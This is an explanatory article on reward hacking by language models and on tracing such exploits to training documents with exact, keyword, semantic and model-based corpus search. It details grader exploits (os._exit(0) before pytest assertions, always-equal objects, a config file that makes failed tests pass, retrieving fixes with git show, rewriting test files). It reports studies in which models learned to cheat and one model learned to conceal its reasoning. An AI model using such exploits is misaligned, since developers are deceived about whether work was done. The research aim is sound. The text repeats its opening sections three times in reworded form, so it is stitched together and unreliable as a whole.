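# Tracing reward exploits back to training documents with corpus search and influence functions

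## Reward exploits, training stages and what it means to trace one

A machine-learning system is reward hacking when it gets a high score from its grader while defeating the purpose of the task, and each particular way of doing this is a reward exploit. Large language models pick up reward exploits mostly in the last part of training, when a program or another model scores their answers and training reinforces the high-scoring ones. By then the model has already trained on trillions of words of text, including software manuals, news stories about misbehaving AI and research papers on reward hacking. Some of those texts may have contributed to the exploit. Training-data attribution means trying to estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a particular behaviour. A developer who could do this for a reward exploit would know which documents to drop or rewrite before training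 the next model.

### How a language model is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of documents. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues a text rather than answering it, according to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026).

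Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to follow instructions. The prediction task stays the same, but the texts are now demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task instead of copying a given response. A grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. For open-ended requests, the grader is often a reward model, a separate neural network that predicts how good an answer is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt, people rank them, and the reward model learns to predict which one people prefer. For mathematics and code, the grader can be a program that compares the final answer with a known one or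 runs tests. It can also be a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a judge.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its Olmo models, so anyone can check how much each stage used. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material with a lot of mathematics and code, then training on another 50 or 100 billion to help the model handle long documents. The version that reasons step by step then goes through supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens of training after the base model for the Olmo 3 family, less than one percent of the total.

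The training stages overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining, so what looks like a document corpus can also contain demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, most of the text does not exist until training begins, because the developer supplies the prompts and the model writes the responses. Nobody can search those responses afterwards unless someone saves them.

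### An exploit in one line of code

When a program ends, it passes a small number, its exit code, to whatever started it. Zero means success. GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status* explains that a program needs only one way to report success but many ways to report different failures. The standard tool for testing Python code, pytest, follows the same convention. Its *Exit codes* page lists 0 for when all tests passed and 1 for when some failed.

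Suppose a coding model is being trained with reinforcement learning and its grader relies on pytest. The model writes a solution file. The test harness, the program that sets up and runs the tests, puts that file next to a test file, starts pytest and reads the exit code. Pytest has to load and run the solution to test it. If the solution contains the line `os._exit(0)`, the whole process stops at that line with exit code zero, before any comparison between the returned and expected values can fail. The harness then records a pass and the model gets full reward, even though its function computed nothing.

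Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, study this exploit and two others that work on the same grader. One returns an object that counts as equal to anything, and the other adds a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed. The researchers knew about these weaknesses beforehand and left them in. Developers also run into exploits they did not plan for. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports models that used `git show` to get the official fix from a project's version history, and models that copied a finished implementation from a leftover build folder.

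A pass alone does not reveal an exploit, since an honest solution passes too. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, get around this by choosing arithmetic puzzles for which the right answer is cheap to check. They compute a proxy reward (did the tests pass?) and a true reward (is the arithmetic correct?), and count an attempt as reward hacking when the proxy is 1 and the true reward is 0. Hu and colleagues add a condition. For a submission s,

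RH(s) = 1 if and only if D(s) ≠ ∅, E_leaky(s) = 1 and E_strict(s) = 0.

Here D(s) is the set of known exploits that a detector finds in the code, E_leaky is the ordinary pytest grader, and E_strict is a second grader that calls the function directly in a separate process and compares its output as text. An early exit returns no value, so it fails the strict grader. The definition combines the conditions because an exit call may sit in a branch that never runs or in a program that solves the task anyway, and the strict grader may reject a submission for reasons unrelated to cheating. The definition still misses some cheating. Some of the models passed even the strict grader by writing the expected outputs into the code, which the detector does not look for. Anyone tracing "the exploit" therefore has to specify which behaviour they mean, and the exit call is convenient because it is short and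 easy to recognise.

### Where the exit call could have come from

The manual is the most innocuous candidate. Its two pages on exit codes don't mention cheating, but a model that has learned their contents and roughly how test harnesses work has the information it needs to construct the exploit.

A model would not need to discover an exploit by itself if it had been trained on an article that describes it. The article might be a research paper or a forum thread, and its author might well disapprove of the exploit. Hu and colleagues generated synthetic training documents around seven facts, one of which is that calling `os._exit(0)` before pytest reaches an assertion is misaligned reward hacking. A document built on that fact explains how to carry out the exploit while condemning it.

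Other texts are about AI models in general, such as a news story or an essay on AI safety whose author claims that models cheat their graders. These need not contain any code. If they matter, it is presumably because they affect what the network learns as normal behavior for an AI system.

Demonstrations are a more direct route, and they can get into fine-tuning data by accident. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions to their puzzles from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and followed common practice by keeping only the 15,599 that passed the tests. In about 1.2 percent of these, o4-mini had tampered with the task, for instance by making the checking function always return True. The filter could not catch these solutions because the tampering made them pass. After fine-tuning on this data, several models that had not previously used the loophole learned to use it during reinforcement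 learning, and two of them did so in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at their peak. Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the same data and hardly ever cheated.

The last candidate is the model's own rewarded attempts. A model may write an exit call by accident, or for some harmless reason, and receive full reward for it. The algorithm then makes the call more likely next time. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models with reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning them on o4-mini's solutions, two learned to cheat. Documents may still have contributed, because both models had been pretrained on text that the experimenters did not control.

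## Reward exploits, training stages and what it means to trace one

Reward hacking is when a machine-learning system gets a high score from whatever grades it while defeating the purpose of the task. A reward exploit is a single instance of this behaviour. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn reward exploits mostly in the last part of their training, when a program or another model scores their answers and training favours the ones that score well. By then, the models have trained on trillions of words of text, including software manuals, news stories about misbehaving AI and research papers on reward hacking. Some of those texts may have contributed to the exploit. Training-data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a particular behaviour. A developer who could do this for a reward exploit would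 know which documents to drop or rewrite before training the next model.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of documents. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues a text rather than answering it, as the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains.

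Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to follow instructions. The training task is still to predict text, but the texts are now demonstrations, which pair instructions with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task instead of copying a given response. A grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. For open-ended requests, the grader is often a reward model, a separate neural network that predicts how good an answer is. In the usual method, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt, people rank them, and the reward model learns to predict which one people prefer. For mathematics and code, an ordinary program can grade attempts by comparing the final answer with a known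 one or by running tests. A general-purpose language model can also be the grader if it is instructed to act as a judge.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so anyone can check the proportions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" it on 100 billion tokens selected for strength in mathematics and code, then using another 50 or 100 billion to train it to handle long documents. The version that reasons step by step then goes through supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all training after the base model at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than one percent of the total.

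The training stages overlap in the kinds of data they use. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into midtraining, so what looks like a document corpus can also contain demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, most of the text does not exist until training begins, because the model writes it in response to the developer's prompts. Nobody can search these attempts afterwards unless someone saves them.

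### An exploit in one line of code

When a program ends, it passes a small number, its exit code, to whatever started it. Zero means success because, as GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status* explains, a program needs only one way to report success but many ways to report different failures. The widely used Python testing tool pytest follows the same convention, and its *Exit codes* page lists 0 for a run in which all tests passed and 1 for a run in which some failed.

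Suppose a coding model is being trained with reinforcement learning and its grader relies on pytest. The model writes a solution file. The test harness, the program that sets up and runs the tests, puts that file next to a test file, starts pytest and reads the exit code. Pytest has to load and run the solution to test it. If the solution contains the line `os._exit(0)`, the whole process stops there with exit code zero, before any comparison between the returned and expected values can fail. The harness then records a pass, and the model earns full reward even though its function computed nothing.

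Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, study this exploit and two others that work on the same grader: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed. They knew about these weaknesses beforehand and left them in. Developers also run into exploits they did not plan for. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that a model used `git show` to get the official fix from a project's version history and, in another case, copied a finished implementation from a leftover build folder.

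A pass alone does not reveal an exploit, since an honest solution passes too. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, get around this by choosing arithmetic puzzles for which the right answer is cheap to check. They compute a proxy reward (did the tests pass?) and a true reward (is the arithmetic correct?), and count an attempt as reward hacking when the proxy is 1 and the true reward is 0. Hu and colleagues add a condition. For a submission s,

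RH(s) = 1 if and only if D(s) ≠ ∅, E_leaky(s) = 1 and E_strict(s) = 0.

Here D(s) is the set of known exploits that a detector finds in the code, E_leaky is the ordinary pytest grader, and E_strict is another grader that calls the function directly in a separate process and compares its output as text. An early exit returns no value, so it fails the strict grader. The definition combines these conditions because an exit call may sit in a branch that never runs or in a program that solves the task anyway, and the strict grader may reject a submission for reasons unrelated to cheating. The definition still misses other cheats. Some of the models passed even the strict grader by writing the expected outputs into the code, which the detector does not look for. Tracing "the exploit" therefore requires specifying which behaviour is meant, and the exit call is convenient because it is short and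 easy to recognise.

### Where the exit call could have come from

The most innocuous candidate is the manual, whose two pages on exit codes don't mention cheating. But a model that has learned what they say and has some idea of how test harnesses work has enough information to construct the exploit.

An article that describes the cheat, perhaps a research paper or a forum thread, would supply the complete method, even though its author might well disapprove. Hu and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on generated texts that look like ordinary documents and assert chosen facts. One of their seven facts is that calling `os._exit(0)` before pytest reaches an assertion is misaligned reward hacking. A document built on that fact contains instructions for the exploit as well as a condemnation of it.

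Other texts discuss AI models in general, such as a news story or an essay whose author claims that models cheat their graders. These need not contain any code. If they matter, it is presumably because they affect what the network learns as normal behavior for an AI system.

Demonstrations are a more direct route, and they can get into fine-tuning data unintentionally. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions to their puzzles from OpenAI's o4-mini and followed common practice by keeping only those that passed the tests, which left 15,599. In about 1.2 percent of these, o4-mini had cheated, for instance by changing the checking code. The filter could not catch them because successful cheats also pass the tests. After fine-tuning on this data, several models that had not previously used the loophole learned to use it during reinforcement learning, and two of them used it in 80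 to 90 percent of attempts at their peak. Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the same data but hardly ever cheated.

The remaining candidate is the rewarded attempts themselves. A model may write an exit call by accident, or for some harmless reason, and receive full reward. The algorithm then makes the call more likely next time. When Khalifa and colleagues put eight off-the-shelf models straight into reinforcement learning, without o4-mini's solutions, two of them learned to cheat. Documents may still have contributed, because both models had been pretrained on text that the experimenters did not control.

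The way a model cheats may indicate which training stage taught it to. Qwen2.5-7B, which had trained on the demonstrations, cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, which had the reinforcement learning but not the demonstrations, changed the target number in the puzzle to one it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a specific way to cheat as well as a tendency to cheat. However, the two models also differ in size, so this comparison is weak evidence.

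## Reward exploits, training stages and what it means to trace one

Reward hacking is behaviour in which a machine-learning system gets a high score from whatever grades it while defeating the purpose of the task, and a reward exploit is one particular way of doing this. Large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, learn reward exploits mostly in the last part of training, when a program or another model scores their answers and training favours the ones that score well. By then the models have already trained on trillions of words of text, including software manuals, news stories about misbehaving AI and research papers on reward hacking itself. Some of those texts may have contributed to the exploit. Training-data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour. A developer who could do this for a reward exploit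 would know which documents to drop or rewrite before training the next model.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of documents. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues a text rather than answering it, as the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains.

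Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to follow instructions. The prediction task is the same, but the texts are now demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses. The model learns to imitate those responses.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task instead of copying a given response. A grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. For open-ended requests, the grader is often a reward model, a separate neural network that predicts how good an answer is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual way to train one. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt, people rank them, and the reward model learns to predict which one people prefer. For mathematics and code, a plain program can grade by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running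 tests. A general-purpose language model instructed to act as a judge can also grade attempts.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its Olmo models, so anyone can check how much was used at each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material rich in mathematics and code, then training on another 50 or 100 billion to get the model used to long documents. The version that reasons step by step then goes through supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens for all training after the base model in the Olmo 3 family, less than one percent of the total.

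Training stages can overlap. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into midtraining, so what looks like a document corpus can contain demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts and the model writes the rest during training, so most of the text does not exist beforehand. Researchers can search the model's attempts afterwards only if someone saved them.

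### An exploit in one line of code

When a program ends, it passes a small number, its exit code, to whatever started it. Zero means success. According to GNU's manual page *3.7.5 Exit Status*, this is because a program needs only one way to report success but many ways to report different failures. The widely used Python testing tool pytest returns 0 if all tests passed and 1 if some failed, according to its *Exit codes* page.

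Suppose a coding model is being trained with reinforcement learning and its grader relies on pytest. The model writes a solution file. The test harness, the program that sets up and runs the tests, puts that file next to a test file, starts pytest and reads the exit code. Pytest has to load and run the solution to test it. If the solution calls `os._exit(0)`, the whole process stops with exit code zero before any check of the returned value can fail. The harness records a pass, and the model earns full reward even though its function computed nothing.

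*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies this exploit and two others that work on the same grader: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed. The researchers knew about these weaknesses beforehand and left them in. Developers also run into exploits they did not plan for. *Maco-RL* (2026), on training coding agents, reports that a model used `git show` to retrieve the official fix from a project's version history. In another case it reports, the model copied a finished implementation from a leftover build folder.

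A pass alone does not reveal an exploit, since an honest solution passes too. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, get around this by choosing arithmetic puzzles for which the right answer is cheap to check. They compute a proxy reward (did the tests pass?) and a true reward (is the arithmetic correct?), and count an attempt as reward hacking when the proxy is 1 and the true reward is 0. Hu and colleagues add a condition. For a submission s,

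RH(s) = 1 if and only if D(s) ≠ ∅, E_leaky(s) = 1 and E_strict(s) = 0.

Here D(s) is the set of known exploits that a detector finds in the code, E_leaky is the ordinary pytest grader, and E_strict is another grader that calls the function directly in a separate process and compares its output as text. An early exit returns no value, so it fails the strict grader. The conditions are needed together because an exit call may sit in a branch that never runs, or in a program that solves the task anyway, and the strict grader may reject a submission for reasons unrelated to cheating. The definition still misses some cheats. Some of the models passed even the strict grader by writing the expected outputs into the code, which the detector does not look for. Tracing "the exploit" requires specifying which behaviour is meant, and the exit call is convenient because it is short and easy to recognise.

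### Where the exit call could have come from

The manual is the most innocuous candidate. Neither of the two pages on exit codes mentions cheating, but a model that has learned their contents and has some idea of how test harnesses work has enough information to construct the exploit.

A document that describes the cheat, such as a research paper or forum thread, would supply the complete method, even though its author might well disapprove of it. Hu and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on generated texts that look like ordinary documents and assert chosen facts. One of their seven facts is that calling `os._exit(0)` before pytest reaches an assertion is misaligned reward hacking. A document built on that fact condemns the exploit and also explains how to carry it out.

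There are also texts about AI models in general, such as a news story or an essay whose author claims that models cheat their graders. These don't have to contain code. If they matter, it is presumably because they affect what the network treats as normal behavior for an AI system.

Demonstrations are a more direct route, and they can get into fine-tuning data by accident. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions to their puzzles from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept only the 15,599 that passed the tests, as is common practice. In about 1.2 percent of these, o4-mini had cheated, for instance by changing the checking code. The filter could not catch these solutions because they passed the tests too. After fine-tuning on this data, several models that had not used the loophole before learned to use it during reinforcement learning, and two of them peaked at using it in 80 to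 90 percent of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the same data but hardly ever cheated.

The rewarded attempts are the remaining candidate. A model may write an exit call by accident, or for some harmless reason, and receive full reward for it. The algorithm then makes the call more likely. When Khalifa and colleagues put eight off-the-shelf models straight into reinforcement learning, without o4-mini's solutions, two of them learned to cheat. Documents may still have contributed, because both models had been pretrained on text that the experimenters did not control.

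The way a model cheats may be a clue to where it learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B, which had trained on the demonstrations, cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, which had only the reinforcement learning, changed the target number in the puzzle to one it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a specific way to cheat as well as a tendency to do it. But the two models also differ in size, so the comparison is weak evidence.

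### Presence, resemblance and causation

Tracing the exit call to a document could mean showing that the document is in the corpus, that it resembles the behaviour, or that the behaviour would be weaker without it. Only the last claim is causal.

Presence in the training data is the easiest to establish. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which takes a model's answer and finds word-for-word matches in its training data within seconds. For one Olmo model, that data contains about 3.2 billion documents. The researchers warn users not to read the matches as causes. Presence still matters because a model cannot have learned anything from an article that was not in its corpus.

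*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) defines both resemblance and causation. A source is corroborative if its content supports the output, meaning that the output matches it exactly, paraphrases it or follows from it. The paper points out that if a different model produced the same output, the same sources would corroborate it. So if two coding models both write `os._exit(0)`, and only one of them trained on the article about the cheat, a search by resemblance will return the article for both.

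A source is contributive if it mattered to this particular model, and the test is a comparison with a model that trained on everything except that source. With D for the training data and s for the document, one can write the effect on the exit call as

Δ(s) = log p(exit call | task; D) − log p(exit call | task; D without s).

Suppose that leaving out the article lowers the probability of the exit call from 20 to 15 percent. Then Δ is about 0.29, and the article contributed. Worledge and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which a document counts only if leaving it out changes the content of the output. The article may not meet that standard, because the model's most likely answer could be the same with or without it. Nobody can retrain a large model once per document, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the effect from a single trained model.

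Even with plain facts, a passage's resemblance to a model's output is a poor guide to whether it caused that output. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared a classical word-matching search with its own influence method on a model of 8 billion parameters. The word search was better at finding passages that state a fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that raised the model's probability of giving the right answer after one more training step on them. Many of those passages did not contain the fact and only reinforced common names or typical kinds of answer. The gap narrowed as models grew and trained for longer. An exploit is not a fact, but something similar could easily happen with the exit call, whose strongest influences might be ordinary scripts that end in a zero exit code.

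Redundancy complicates the causal claim. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, note that a corpus may state one fact in dozens of differently worded articles. The fact that exit code 0 means success must appear in far more places than that. A model trained without one of the manuals would still learn the convention from the others, so each manual's individual effect is close to zero, even if a model that had seen none of them would never write the exit call. For knowledge this common, the causal question only makes sense for groups of documents.

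Removing a pretraining document properly means repeating all the later training stages, and the results of reinforcement learning vary between runs. For this reason, Jose and Stastny (2026) ran each condition four or five times in *Shallow Beliefs*, which uses a `sys.exit(0)` version of the exploit. In some runs, the model never learned to cheat. "Weaker without the document" therefore has to mean that the exploit rate is lower over several runs.

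### Knowing an exploit and being disposed to use it

A model knows an exploit if it can explain it or carry it out on request. It is disposed to use the exploit if it does so unasked when the exploit would work on the grader. Hu and colleagues showed that a model's disposition can change while its knowledge stays the same. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by reinforcement learning with a system prompt that described and condemned tricks such as the exit call. Before and after training, they asked it six two-option questions on whether such tricks are reward hacks. The model identified them as hacks both times, but after training nearly all of its passing submissions were hacks.

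Strong models differ in the same way. The researchers showed unmodified models five passing submissions from a "teammate" that had learned the exit exploit. Of the models' own submissions, 28 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were confirmed hacks, compared with 0.2 percent of GPT-5.5's, although GPT-5.5 very likely understood the trick.

Knowledge and disposition may also come from different documents. For example, a manual can only supply knowledge, while a text about cheating AI models with no code in it can only supply disposition. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that such texts can shift how often a model cheats. Many documents supply both. Jose and Stastny trained a model on texts that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and it then learned to cheat sooner during reinforcement learning. They attributed this to both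 the factual knowledge and the favourable framing. The framing may have mattered more, since the system prompt already hinted at the hacks, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

A disposition can be narrow or broad. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, the broad tendency to do whatever one believes the grader rewards. A model can habitually skip difficult tests without reasoning about graders, and a reward-seeking model can behave well while it believes good behaviour will be rewarded. If the exit call is a narrow habit, it probably comes from demonstrations and rewarded attempts that contain the call. If it comes from reward-seeking, the documents behind it may discuss graders without mentioning exit codes, and a search for the exit call would miss them.

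## Searching the corpus for documents about graders and exploits

Corpus search finds training documents by their wording or meaning, but does not measure their effect on the model. It needs only the text and an index, so it is a first step that takes little compute when a model has learned an exploit like the exit call. Methods range from looking up an exact string to having a language model read every document, and each misses documents that another would find.

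### Exact phrases

Scanning trillions of words for every query would take too long, so researchers index the text beforehand. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the string `aabaca`, counting positions from 0, the list is 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. The first four entries are the positions of "a", and the occurrences of any longer phrase are also next to each other in the list. A program can therefore count a phrase by finding where its block starts and ends. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the corpus size, so a corpus a thousand times larger needs only about ten more steps. The index for 1.4 trillion tokens took two days to build on one machine, fills about 10 terabytes, and returns a count in under 20 milliseconds.

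That index is several times as large as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a compressed relative of the suffix array that is only 44 percent the size of the corpus. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on a single machine. Lookups are slower but still take only seconds.

A search for `os._exit(0)` in such an index returns every file that contains exactly those characters. Most of these files probably have nothing to do with cheating, since programmers use the call legitimately to end child processes. Infini-gram can search for documents that contain several phrases at once, and adding "pytest" would remove many of these. The search misses `sys.exit(0)`, the version of the exploit that Jose and Stastny used. It also misses programs that import `_exit` under another name and articles that explain the trick in prose.

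OLMoTrace, the tracing tool by Liu and colleagues, uses an infini-gram index but starts from the model's whole answer, so the user does not have to choose a phrase. For each position in the answer, it finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data, then drops any run that lies inside a longer one. A run may not continue past a full stop or a line break. OLMoTrace keeps the runs made of the rarest tokens, roughly one for every twenty tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten passages for each. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how many keywords they share with the prompt and the answer. For an average answer of 458 tokens, finding the runs and fetching the passages takes about 4.5 seconds.

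This works less well for the exit call, which is short and made of common pieces, so the program would probably discard it in favour of longer and rarer strings elsewhere in the same file. Code is also harder to match because programmers rename things. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on snippets longer than 15, because every new name interrupts the match. Renaming is unlikely to affect the exit call itself, since its name comes from Python's standard library, but it can affect the code around it.

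An exact search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the corpus did not contribute to the behaviour. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce when given the first. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still reproduce about 40 percent of the passages. Some remained in the data as near-identical copies or shorter fragments, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having been trained on that passage. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1 percent. A searcher should therefore look for fragments and near copies before concluding that a text is absent.

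### Keywords

Keyword search drops the requirement that the words stand together. The usual scoring rule is BM25, which OLMoTrace also uses for its final ranking. For a query q and a document d,

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k + 1) / [f(t, d) + k · (1 − b + b · |d| / L)],

where the sum runs over the words t in the query. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length and L is the average length. IDF(t) is larger for words that few documents contain, so "pytest" counts for more than "code". The constant k limits how much repetition helps, and b corrects for the fact that long documents contain more of everything.

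For the query "exit code zero pytest assertion reward", BM25 would rank an article about the exploit highly even if the article never included the call itself. It would miss a forum thread advising people to quit before the checker tests anything, because the thread shares no words with the query.

A searcher can add synonyms, but a longer list of terms brings in more irrelevant text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote a list of nearly 700 terms to remove discussion of AI from a pretraining corpus. Some terms, such as "OpenAI" or "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), flag a document on their own, while others do so only in combination, such as "robot" with "manipulates". They aimed to catch all 230 documents in a hand-labelled test set that show AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus.

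The final list flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, about 46 billion of its 500 billion tokens. Much of the flagged text is about software, biology or the military. One flagged document is a podcast transcript that advertises a course on professional networking before a guest speculates about war between intelligent species. Tice and colleagues accepted such mistakes because they cared more about not missing relevant documents. That is reasonable for deleting text, but it leaves someone tracing an exploit with 46 billion tokens to read.

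### Meaning

Semantic search can find the forum thread, because it compares meanings and not words. It starts by splitting every document into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model, a neural network trained for this purpose, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The searcher's query goes through the same network, and the program returns the passages whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity with the query's vector:

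cos(q, d) = q · d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

Embedding search is feasible for a complete training corpus. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, embedded all the training data of their 8-billion-parameter model as about 11 billion passages. If each vector had 768 two-byte numbers, the vectors would fill about 17 terabytes. Comparing a query with every vector would be slow, so a large index normally groups similar vectors and searches only the groups closest to the query. This method occasionally misses a good match.

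The bare exit call is a poor query here because its vector would mostly reflect that it is Python code for ending a process, so the nearest passages would be about ending processes in Python. A sentence such as "a program ends itself before the tests run so that the test tool reports success" should work better. But a passage with one relevant sentence among twenty others may still not rank highly, because its vector represents the whole passage.

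Semantic search also has trouble telling a document that contains the crucial information from one that is only about the same subject. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) measured this by training nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, asking the models short questions about them, and checking whether search methods could find the article behind each answer. The corpus also contained decoys, which kept an article's subject and much of its wording but lacked the facts needed for the answer. The researchers asked some questions plainly and disguised others, for instance as role-play. On average, the best of eleven standard keyword and semantic methods had a correct article among its first ten results only 37.3 percent of the time. A ranking model trained to reject decoys reached 52.2 percent. For the exit call, a decoy would be a thread about pytest's exit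 codes that never mentions stopping the process early.

Search looks better than this in many other evaluations. According to *DATE-LM* (2025), keyword and similarity search often beat gradient-based scoring, which uses the trained model to estimate a document's effect. The paper attributes those earlier results to wording shared between the answers and their sources, and reports that search lost in a test that relied less on shared wording. A reward exploit may share little wording with the documents behind it.

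### Having a language model read everything

A language model can answer questions about a document that no similarity score captures, such as whether it explains how to pass a test without doing the task and whether the author approves. Asking these questions would separate the article that condemns the exit call from one that recommends it, and would also find a short story in which a robot fools its examiners.

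Running a large model on every document takes a lot of compute, so developers can have it label a sample and train a smaller model to imitate the labels. Madsen and colleagues built a labelling system called Atlas in a similar way. They extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into about 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to assign these concepts to passages and ran it on more than a trillion tokens. Looking up a concept after the passages are labelled takes very little compute. But the labels only help if somebody thought of the right category in advance, and a general list of concepts may well include "software testing" but not "ending the test process early".

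Small error rates also matter a lot at this scale. Suppose that 3,200 documents in a corpus of 3.2 billion explain the exploit. A labeller that catches 95 percent of them finds 3,040. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other documents, it adds 3.2 million false hits, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged documents are relevant. It therefore makes sense to narrow down the corpus with a fast keyword or semantic search, then use a strong language model to read what is left.

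### Choosing what to search for

All of these methods except OLMoTrace need a query or a question, and the exploit itself is the obvious source. For the exit call, a searcher could begin with the literal string and its variants, then describe the mechanism in words, and then describe the purpose, which is to pass the tests without solving the task. Finally, the searcher could leave out the code and look for texts about AI models that cheat their graders. Each broader search finds documents that could have contributed less directly, but also returns more text unrelated to the exploit.

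The model's own reasoning can also supply search terms. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an unusual name or phrase in it may come straight from a training document. For example, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the researchers had trained a Llama model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models. When a user asked why it gave odds alongside percentages, the model attributed the habit to flaws in reward models and cited a University of Oxford study from December 2024. Anyone with access to the training data could have found the documents by searching for that study.

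Stated reasoning is not always a good guide. Madsen and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can give a plausible reason that has little to do with how the model produced its answer. Models can also learn to conceal what they are doing. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained the Llama model to do this, it answered the same question by saying that odds were simply a helpful way to express probabilities.

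When the model does not provide any search terms, comparing it with an earlier version may supply some. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both versions on ordinary web text and records which tokens the later version assigns a higher probability at each point. Tokens that repeatedly become more likely hint at what the model trained on between the two versions, even if the web text is about something else. On models with implanted biases, this method found tokens related to about a third of the biases, and those tokens could serve as search terms.

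### Comparing hits with a base rate

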